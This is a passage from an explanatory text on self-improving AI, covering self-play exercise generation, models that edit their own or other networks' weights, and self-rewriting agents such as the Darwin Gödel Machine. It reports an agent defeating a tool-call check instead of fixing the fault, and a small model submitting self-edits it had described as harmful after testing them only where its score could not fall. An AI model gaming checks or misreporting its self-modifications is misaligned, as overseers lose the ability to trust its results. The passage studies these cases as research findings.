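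Pu, Weng and colleagues then let some of the invalid tasks through, using the agreement reward. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on separate test problems barely moved. As the share rose from 20% to 40%, accuracy on those test problems fell from 0.651 to 0.004. A broader average that included easier and less related tests was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so an engineer who watched only that average would have mistaken the collapse for a disappointing run.

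Even with the strict check, the model's learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, and the solver kept learning from old tasks only for a while.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier groups had. Their solver worked on 3,323 target problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When the proposer's reward depended only on the success rate, its problems became long and contorted. More than 80% ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The proposer's problems earned a good reward because they were difficult but solvable, but they did little to help the solver with the targets.

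The remedy was to give the proposer an unsolved target problem and ask for an easier, related one. A frozen copy of the model, called the guide, then scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The guide raised the projected long-run success rate only from 65.5% to 67.1%. Showing the proposer the targets mattered more. With neither the targets nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. With both, a model with 7 billion weights eventually solved more of the targets than a model with 671 billion did in four attempts at each. People still influenced the scoring through the guide's instructions, which Bailey and colleagues revised after reading many generated problems and noting their flaws.

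Self-set tasks can also lack variety. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that they can look different while exercising the same reasoning skills, and that training can return to the same kinds of task from one round to the next. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where a model writes exercises in using software tools, a general request for diverse tasks produced only a few patterns. Its designers restored variety by specifying how often each subject and number of tools should come up, which gave them back control over part of the task distribution.

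### The loop between policy and data

In ordinary training, a designer can read the data set before the first update. When the learner's own behaviour determines the data, each data set depends on all the earlier ones:

$$D_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \theta_t, E), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \text{update}(\theta_t, D_t, R)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step *t*, $D_t$ for the data the learner collects with those weights, *E* for the environment and what the learner can reach in it, and *R* for the reward. The policy determines which data the learner collects, and training on them changes the policy, so an early accident can affect everything that follows.

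A simple learner shows how an error can last. Option A always gives 0.6 points. Option B gives 1 point 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The learner tries each once, then always picks the option with the higher average so far. In one run out of five, B gives 0 on the first try, so the learner never tries it again. After 1,000 choices, the learner has 999 results for A, one for B, and about 200 points fewer than it would have received from B. More experience doesn't help, because all of it is with A. Two successes with B would have raised its average to 0.67 and corrected the error. If the designer made the learner choose at random 5% of the time, it would try B about 25 times in 1,000 choices, which would almost certainly be enough.

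A fixed data set with 500 results for each option would have prevented the error. In self-play, a similar gap can form in the exercises. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes proposers that favour tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as subtle metaphors. If the proposer never sets such a task, the training record won't show that the solver is weak at it. Outside code and mathematics, there may be no reliable success rate to show which tasks are too easy or too hard.

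Designers of such a system choose the environment, access and reward instead of the training set. In Absolute Zero, these were Python, the list of forbidden modules and the two reward formulas. These choices limit what the model can learn but do not determine which programs it will study. An engineer can still inspect the pool of tasks afterwards. Undoing a bad stretch of training requires restoring the earlier pool along with the earlier weights, because otherwise the restored model would resume learning from the tasks added during that stretch.

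## Models that change their own weights

In Absolute Zero, the model chose its own exercises, but a human-written reinforcement-learning rule still computed every change to its weights. In November 2026, two groups of researchers removed that rule as well and had language models write the new weight values themselves. By contrast, companies almost always freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so every user gets the same weights.

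### Why companies freeze their models

One reason is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a network learned earlier. It can happen even in the spam filter. Suppose "prize" and "claim" each have a weight of 2, so a message with both words adds up to 4 and gets a 98% probability of spam. The user then joins the jury of a book prize and marks many messages containing "prize" and "jury" as wanted. Gradient descent lowers the weights of both words by the same amount. When "prize" has fallen from 2 to −1 and "jury" from 0 to −3, the new messages correctly get a probability of 2%. But a scam message with "prize" and "claim" now adds up to only 1, and its probability has dropped to 73%.

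Weights of 2 for "prize" and −6 for "jury" would have handled the new mail equally well and left the scam at 98%. But the new mail contains no scams, so training on it does not steer gradient descent toward those weights. Each weight in a language model affects a vast range of answers, so nobody can list everything a change will disturb. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old examples into the new training, if they kept those examples and can pay for the extra computing.

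A model that keeps changing is also harder to test. A developer tests one set of weights and then releases it. If the model kept learning from its users after release, the test results would soon apply to a version that nobody was using. If each user had a separate copy, the developer would have to test a different version for each user.

People disagree about how much a model loses when its weights are frozen. Continual learning means learning from a stream of new experience without losing what was learned before. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of it would hold language models back at work. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* makes a similar complaint that leading models cannot build up knowledge from their own experience,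 even though they score above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which experts with doctorates score about 70%. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in early 2026 that broad training and long inputs may make continual learning unnecessary.

One advantage of notes and long inputs is that the designer can read and delete them. But the model has to process them again for every answer, while a change to its weights adds no computation to later answers.

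Nested Learning, which Google researchers proposed in November 2025, treats a network and its optimiser as learning problems nested inside one another, each updating at its own rate. In an ordinary transformer, what attention stores changes with every word, while the weights never change after training. The researchers' test model, Hope, adds blocks of weights that update at rates in between, so that fast blocks can take in new material while slow ones keep older knowledge. In their tests, Hope did better than standard transformers of the same size, but the models were small, and the design slows forgetting without eliminating it.

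*Learning Long Context at Inference* describes TTT-E2E, a method that applies MAML's logic to reading. The inner loop splits a text into chunks of 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. After each chunk, the inner loop updates the fully connected layers in the last quarter of the network. The outer loop measures how well the model predicts text after these updates and adjusts the weights to make the updates more helpful. The designers still write the update rule and decide which part of the network it may change.

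### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which lets the model help determine what the update rule works on. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* quotes Pari describing the aim as a model "that can keep improving itself".

In its main experiment, the model first reads a passage, *c*, and writes a "self-edit", *e*, which here is a list of facts and implications drawn from the passage. A fine-tuning step then trains a temporary copy of the model on this text by gradient descent. Finally, the copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop tries several self-edits for each passage and rewards the ones that helped:

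$$e \sim M_\theta(\cdot \mid c), \qquad \theta' = \text{FineTune}(\theta, e), \qquad r(e) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ answers better than } \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then trains the model to write more self-edits like the rewarded ones. In Pu and colleagues' terms, the fine-tuning step changes the policy *h*, and the outer loop changes the bias *B* by improving the material the model learns from.

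For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by the model before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes by the model after two rounds of reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

Training on the passage itself barely helped, so the gain depends heavily on how the text is rewritten. The outer loop added about 7 points, which made the small model's notes as useful for its own training as notes written by GPT-4.1.

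In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights instead chose training settings, such as the step size and ways of varying the examples, for a few simple grid puzzles. It solved 20% of them before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after. The researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the right settings, so the result measures how well it chose settings and gives little evidence of how hard a puzzle it could solve.

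The researchers then applied self-edits for one passage after another to the same model. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it did not collapse. This was partly because the reward for each edit depended only on that edit's own passage, not on whether the model kept older knowledge.

People still control much of how SEAL learns. The outer loop needs questions with known answers for every passage it trains on, and someone must supply them before the model can learn what makes good notes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, add that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode and that gradient descent still determines how every weight changes.

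### One model edits another

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his colleagues published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, describing how a language model changed another network's weights without gradient descent. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, modified Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion weights that solved only 7.9% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Astra could load the weights in Python, run the small model on training problems and read its answers.

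The small model kept repeating itself, and 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to the Russian report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). Astra traced the repetition to one direction in layers 15 and 19 and corrected it by changing 131,072 weights (0.016% of the total). The share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1%, and the score rose to 48.1%. The model's score also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, and from 21% to 62.3% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

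Before the edit, the model finished only about 7% of its answers to MATH-500, so its score of 7.9% was about as high as it could get. After the edit, it finished about 67%. The small model evidently could already do much of the mathematics but was failing to finish its answers. Takehi's group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped, and got no significant improvement. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary slips in arithmetic and algebra, with no single cause that an edit could remove.

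Astra also fixed a faulty control network by editing 3.5% of its weights, and identified which video game a small network played from its weights. In a single reply and without tools, it wrote a network of 20,486 weights to play a version of Breakout. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that this network scored 517 points, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

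Others could check the group's experiments quickly because it had published complete logs, which Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* counts as a strength. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using several attempts per task and grading rules fixed before any data came in. It also repeats the largest claim with a control for temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word. More randomness can also break a loop, so without this control an elaborate edit might be doing only what a user could do by raising the temperature.

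How much Astra understood is in dispute. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the prompt in the game experiment explained what each input meant, and that the first layer's weights matched positions on the screen directly. When the paper's own test model could run neither code nor the network, it relied on local arithmetic and prior expectations instead of tracing how information flowed through the weights. The paper also reports that in the MIT work, Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns.

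The paper warns that a successful edit may come from search rather than understanding. The successful session on Qwen took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia, and Astra tested its guesses on mathematics problems along the way, so search clearly played some part. Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks Astra was probably able to do this only because its training data covered similar experiments by people. The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

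For a designer, whether a model understands the fault it is repairing matters most when the edit has side effects, because a model that understood the fault could identify what else the same weights do. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, finds that language models can write working control networks from scratch but are not precise enough to repair a large language model without serious damage elsewhere. Editing weights without gradient descent therefore doesn't solve the problem behind catastrophic forgetting, since every edit still changes weights that other abilities depend on.

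### A model edits itself

The MIT group named self-editing as future work, and others took it up within weeks. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights. At the start of a session, the model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics and receives the graded answers. It then takes one action per turn. It can run Python code that reads and replaces its weights, answer practice problems with and without its current edit, or read its hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. It may run the network up to 20 times and its code up to 200 times.

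The software blocks gradients and optimisers. It also rejects edits that multiply a whole matrix by one number, since these could act like a change in sampling temperature. During the session, an edit affects only the test runs. The model that writes the code keeps its original weights, so an edit that ruins mathematical ability in the test runs cannot impair the model's judgement of that edit.

In one early session, 80.5% of the practice answers ran past a limit of 4,096 tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model set out to find what kept it from stopping. It compared its average hidden states on answers that finished and answers that ran out, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction *u*. It then weakened what a layer writes along that direction:

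$$W' = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

Here *W* is one of the layer's output matrices and α is the share to remove. A matrix with four numbers is enough to show the effect. Take *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.5:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} - 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.1\\0.2&1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the old matrix gives (3, 4), which points along *u*, and the new one gives half that, (1.5, 2). For the input (−3, 2), both give (−4, 3), which is at right angles to *u*. The edit changes all four numbers in the matrix but affects the output only along *u*. An engineer comparing the two matrices entry by entry could therefore miss how simple the edit is.

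The model first tried such edits in layers 56 and 48, where the two kinds of answers differed most, but the edits mostly made it worse. It then moved to layer 8, estimated the direction from 20 answers of each kind, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices. This raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each. The gain barely passed the significance test the researchers had fixed in advance.

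### Testing an edit

To judge an edit, the session runs a paired test. The edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, so differences in difficulty between problems cancel out. For problem *i*, $d_i$ is the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the unedited model gets right. With *m* problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

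$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(d_i-\hat{\delta})^2}$$

Suppose each model answers four problems twice. The unedited model gets 2, 1, 0 and 0 answers right, and the edited model gets 2, 2, 1 and 0. The differences in the fraction correct are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the average gain is 25 points, with a standard error of about 14. This gain could easily be luck, because it is less than about two standard errors. Pairing doesn't remove all the luck, because even the same model with the same seed can give different answers on two runs.

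For a second set of sessions, Fan and colleagues added an acceptance test that the model couldn't influence. They set aside 300 practice problems, and the software tried the model's chosen edit once on 256 of them. The model saw the result and then submitted the edit or withdrew it. These are the first eight sessions:

| Session | Edit | Gain in the acceptance test (standard error) | Decision | Held-out accuracy (57.2% before) |
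|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher time-step bias in 7 layers | 2.5 (1.2) | submit | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction in layer 63, α = 5 | 6.6 (1.5) | submit | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | | withdraw | |
| 5 | Higher decay rate in layer 62 | 0.2 (1.2) | withdraw | |
| 6 | Lower decay rate in 9 layers | 0.2 (1.2) | withdraw | |
| 8 | Higher time-step bias in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 (1.2) | submit | 63.8% |

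The edits from sessions 2 and 8 improved the model by far more than chance would explain. The best one, from session 8, didn't use the formula above. It added 0.5 to a setting that, according to the model's own explanation, makes these layers lose old information faster. The session 2 edit used the formula with α = 5, which reversed the direction rather than just weakening it, leaving −4 times the original amount.

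The edits from sessions 1 and 8 got the same result in the acceptance test, but on the held-out evaluation one gained about half a point and the other 6.6 points. The acceptance test allowed 4,096 tokens per answer and the held-out evaluation 16,384, so they measured somewhat different abilities. A designer who used only the acceptance test could not have known which edit would gain more.

Fan and colleagues correctly write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but this gives a misleading picture of progress. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not accumulate. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three different scores will be in rising order one time in six by chance.

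The gain also came largely from the model finishing more of its answers. At the longer limit, 33.6% of the original model's answers ran out of tokens, compared with 26.1% after the edit from session 8. That drop of 7.5 points is close to the 6.6-point rise in accuracy. Only about a sixth of the unfinished answers had ended in a loop, and the rest were too long. A higher token limit might recover some of the same answers, but each would use more tokens. The edit is still useful, because a model that reaches its conclusions sooner is a better model, but it is no evidence that a model can write new knowledge into its own weights.

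### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to smaller models of the same family. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. About 90% of its code failed, and at one point it described itself as a text model without weights it could change. The 4-billion-weight model tested itself 17 times. In each test, the original version solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none, but the model kept making changes until it had altered 240 tensors, or blocks of weights. It undid all the changes at the end.

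The 9-billion-parameter model added random noise to its last layers and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, so no edit could lower its score. It wrote in its summary that the changes had "made things worse or had no effect", but it submitted them anyway. Its held-out accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer became garbled text that ran to the token limit. The model had no acceptance test on reserved problems. Such a test would have exposed the damage, although the model would still have made the final decision.

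The researchers conclude that models' ability to edit themselves emerges with scale. The models worked in strikingly different ways, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. In the one session where the 27-billion-parameter model had the same token limit as the smaller models, it also kept no edit.

Because a failed session may just mean there was nothing to fix, the researchers also tested the 27-billion model on a copy they had damaged. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong noise, and it then solved no problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It compared the largest weight in each matrix with the typical one and found a ratio of 1,397 in layer 30, against at most 162 in the others it checked. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others.

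The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but made the repair worse with 19 unnecessary changes. The repair also worked on images, which no session had used. Accuracy across six image benchmarks rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. An edit tested only on written mathematics can therefore change how a model handles images. Here the effect was beneficial, but the researchers would have missed it if they hadn't tested the model on images.

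### When the edited model writes the next edit

In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the original model is always the editor. Zhang and Li's system, SelfWrite, hands that job to the edited model. Their starting point is Qwen3.8-27B, a later model from the same developer, and each generation has four steps:

1. The current model answers 500 fresh mathematics problems four times each, and can read its answers and reasoning.
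2. In eight separate sessions, it studies its weights and hidden states and writes a program that builds an edit.
3. The software tests each edit on a fixed set of 500 problems that the model never sees.
4. The edit with the largest gain above zero becomes part of the weights, and the new model starts the next generation.

The designers also limit the size of each edit. An edit's rank is the number of independent directions it affects, and the edit in the 2×2 example has rank one. In any matrix, an edit's rank can be at most 64, and its overall magnitude can be at most 10% of the matrix's.

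Zhang and Li report these results on the acceptance set, where 500 problems with four answers each give 2,000 answers. The last column follows from their percentages:

| Generation | Accuracy | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.95% | | |
| 1 | 75.15% | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 75.65% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 75.75% | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 76.45% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | 76.45% | 0.00 | 0 |

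The software kept no candidate from the fifth generation, so the final model is from the fourth. On 500 problems not used for selection, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. This gain of 1.45 points is smaller than the 2.50-point gain on the acceptance set, as expected when the software keeps the best of eight candidates each time.

Zhang and Li give no margin of error for these gains. Fan and colleagues' evaluation, which used about as many problems and twice as many answers to each, had 95% intervals of about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. By that rough standard, the held-out gain could be close to zero, and the two extra answers in the third generation mean very little. Zhang and Li also don't report how much of the gain came from more answers being finished and how much came from better reasoning.

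The researchers write that the editor improves together with the model. This would be the study's most important result, because a system whose edits make it a better editor would be learning how to learn. But the gains don't show this, since they shrink, recover once and then stop. The study also lacks the comparison that could settle the question, in which the original model keeps writing the edits for its successors. If its edits worked as well as the successors' own, the edited models would be better at mathematics but no better at editing.

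People also shaped the edits more than the term "self-editing" implies. In their prompt, Zhang and Li recommend comparing hidden states on right and wrong answers and removing the difference, and they supply a function that does so. Fan and colleagues supply a similar function. The models choose the layer, the examples and the strength, but the designers gave them a promising kind of edit in advance. Both studies are recent preprints that use Qwen models, and all the edits came from work on mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

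### Reading and undoing a self-written edit

An edit that a model writes to its own weights is easier to read than the result of ordinary training. Gradient descent slightly changes billions of numbers, while the best edit in Fan and colleagues' study can be described in one sentence. Zhang and Li store each accepted edit as a short program with its output, so an engineer can rerun it. But an engineer who understands the edit may still not know its consequences. Adding 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers affects everything the model does, and the published gain is only in mathematics.

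Subtracting one of SelfWrite's edits may not restore the exact earlier weights, because the computer rounds the weights after each edit, so it's safer to keep a full copy. The edits also build on one another. If engineers found a fault in the first edit and removed only that one, the other three would remain, though nobody had tested them without the first. Returning to the last tested version before the fault would mean losing all four edits.

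A withdrawal can also fail for a simple technical reason. In Fan and colleagues' first session, the 27-billion-parameter model decided to withdraw its edit but put the code for removing it in its final message, where the software did not run code. The edit to ten matrices therefore stayed on the disk. The researchers noticed this, and counted the edit as withdrawn based on the model's stated decision. In a deployed system, the next user would have got the edited weights.

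## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools and code

A self-update can pass a test by luck, as some of the edits in Fan and colleagues' sessions may have. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that would avoid this problem by rewriting its code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite was useful. It could rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for rewrites. The designers of today's self-rewriting agents have gone back to testing rewrites instead of requiring proof. Their agents often leave the language model's weights unchanged and rewrite its harness, which is the instructions, memory, tools and code around the model.

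### Proof before every rewrite

The Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the outside world, for example by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that it is useful. Its proofs start from axioms, statements that the designer supplies and the machine takes as true. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also define a utility function, the quantity that the machine has to maximise. A typical choice is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

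$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\Big]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its environment, *r*(τ) the reward at time τ, *t* the present and *T* the end. The symbol μ stands for the probabilities with which the environment reacts, which the axioms may describe only in part. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

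$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code})$$

The value of keeping the present code includes the value of any later rewrite it might find, so a rewrite has to be worth more than waiting for a better one. Suppose the machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 point per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 2 points per step but delete the proof searcher. If ten more steps of searching would find a rewrite that earns 3 points per step, waiting is worth 10 + 270 = 280 points and A only 200, so the machine can't prove that A is useful. If the search would take 60 steps, waiting is worth 60 + 120 = 180 points, and the machine can adopt A. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. According to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, even a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher can be globally optimal.

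The guarantee's value depends on whether the axioms are true and whether the utility function matches what the designer wants. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an axiom states that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits of memory read "11", on the assumption that only outside inputs can change those bits. A machine with this axiom will favour rewrites that make the bits read "11" more often. The proof doesn't cover whether the designer wanted that, or whether a fault in the real hardware could also set the bits. The designer sets the goal in advance and knows that every rewrite will serve it if the axioms are true, but can't predict what the code will become.

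The machine also has to forgo some good rewrites because it can't prove that they are useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. Other proofs exist but may take too long to find. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out programs that generate proofs, which can reach some long proofs much sooner.

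Even a fast proof searcher would need axioms that nobody can write for a modern agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. The effect of even this apparently useful tool depends on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may hinder another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until language-model agents arrived, and the practical systems it describes test their changes instead of proving them useful.

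Schmidhuber was not worried by the limits of proof, reasoning that people can't do much either when a rewrite can't be proved useful. But engineers routinely adopt useful changes without proof, after trying them out.

### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues automated this trying out. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each of 80 rounds then produces one new agent:

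1. The software picks a parent from the archive, a store of earlier agents.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The software tries the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

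An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version of the rule, each agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that scores 40% and has one child gets 0.2, as does one that scores 20% and has none. Choosing among these three, the software would pick the highest-scoring agent one time in five and each of the others two times in five.

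| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a sample of its tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python projects, while Polyglot covers several programming languages. As with SelfWrite's edits, lower scores on problems that weren't used for selection are unsurprising.

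The changes were ones a programmer might have made. The first agent could only overwrite whole files. A descendant added a command that replaces one exact piece of text and makes no change if that text is missing or occurs more than once. Many later agents built on it. Other agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which supports the claim that better agents also made better changes. The SelfWrite study lacked this comparison. The other control kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later progress harder. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and an acceptance test that kept only improvements would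 have discarded both.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI found in early 2026 that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The first and best agents used the same model, so these faults probably don't explain the whole rise in score, but they make its size hard to interpret. The best agent's result on Polyglot is better evidence of improvement, because it scored 28.9% there, about twice the first agent's score. An agent developed on Polyglot and then tested on SWE-bench Verified gained less,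 scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%.

### An agent that defeated the check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the system repair a fault in its agents. The language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result as plain text when its input grew very long. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the software inserted special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding such imitations and up to one more for using real tools throughout. After 150 rounds, one agent had a perfect score of 2.0, and another, with 1.67, had partly fixed the fault.

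The paper also describes an agent that raised its measured score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault. The check looks only for markers, so it would pass an agent whose model still invented tool calls if the markers no longer showed up. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when they left it visible.

Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with the same score as its utility function could have correctly proved that defeating the check was useful.

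### Improving the improver

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The design also relies on the task being coding, because an agent that writes better code is likely to be better at rewriting itself. Getting better at reading X-rays would give an agent no such advantage. Outside coding, the designers need to make the improvement procedure editable and judge it by the gains it later produces. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the procedure editable.

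In *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly test whether such a procedure improves. In their system, MetaRSI-v1, one component writes training data from the system's own attempts, a second edits the harness and a third trains the weights. A scheduler decides which of them acts next and can order a rewrite of the instructions a component uses to diagnose failures and propose changes. After each complete round, called a term, a meta agent revises the scheduler's instructions.

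Nothing revises the meta agent. No component can edit the evaluator, the held-out problems, the rule for releasing a new version or the record of resources spent. If the system could edit these, it could raise its score without improving.

A single open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played every part. On four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics, one term raised its average score by 10.9 points. With the same budget, the best fixed order of the three components gained 7.3. Tan and colleagues then took the version released after the first term and improved it in two separate runs, once with the original improver and once with the revised one:

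| | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the second term | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in the fifth term | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

Both runs began the second term with the same system and budget, so the 2.3-point difference comes from the improver. This is fairly good evidence that the procedure became better at improving the system. Progress did not accelerate, since the gains shrank from term to term with either improver. The revised improver had learned from work on the same four benchmarks, so it might have no advantage on other kinds of task.

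*Learning Meta-Skills for Agent Harness Design in Test-Time AI4AI* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records its improvements as written notes. One model, the Builder, writes a harness for another model, the Target, which does the task. The Builder then reviews what happened and may add or revise a note, called a meta-skill, which states when support is needed, what to provide and how the Target should use it. For example, if an agent might edit a file after checking it, the note specifies a tool that tracks versions and repeats the check.

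The Builder learned from about a tenth of the tasks in two benchmarks, one of office-style workflows and one of discovering physical laws by experiment. The researchers then froze its notes, and the Builder used them to write a new harness for each remaining task. Across three Targets, the average score was 65.3% with the notes and 56.4% without them. When the Targets received the notes directly, with no harness built from them, they averaged 53.3%, so the notes evidently helped more once the Builder had turned them into tools and checks.

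The same model can also be both Builder and Target. In three such settings, with two Gemini models, the learned notes raised the score by an average of 18.71 points over harnesses that the model built without them. This gain required no change to the model's weights and no stronger teacher. However, Qian and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and they didn't count the Builder's computation in the Target's budget.

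People still fixed a large part of each system:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' instructions, tools and workflow | Model weights, benchmarks, archive rules, choice of parents |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Data, harness, weights, the components' instructions, the schedule | Meta agent, evaluator, held-out problems, release rule, resource record |
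| Learned harness design | The Builder's notes and the harness for each task | Both models' weights, evaluator, Target's budget, the procedure for revising notes |

In Pu and colleagues' terms, the Builder's notes belong to the bias *B*, and a fixed procedure revises them, as in ordinary meta-learning. MetaRSI-v1 also revises part of that procedure, *U*, but the hierarchy still ends in something a person wrote.

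### Training a model to train models

An improver can also get better through changes to its weights. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model, GLM-5.3, on records of other training runs and then tested it on PostTrainBench. This benchmark gives an agent ten hours on one H100 chip to make a model do well on a given task. The model has 4 billion weights and has had only general pretraining. The agent has to find or write training data, train the model, check the results and submit a final version. The six tasks cover competition mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, writing, health questions and programming.

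The training set has 350 complete records of such experiments, including their failed attempts. The researchers kept a record only if the trained model had closed more than half the gap between the pretrained model and its official instruction-tuned version. Since a successful run can still contain bad decisions, they had GLM-5.3 judge each decision three times. They excluded messages with poor decisions from the training objective but left them in the text so the model could still read the mistakes.

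| Who trained the small model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (pretraining only) | 15.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 36.56 |
| GLM-5.3 fine-tuned on the full records | 45.61 |
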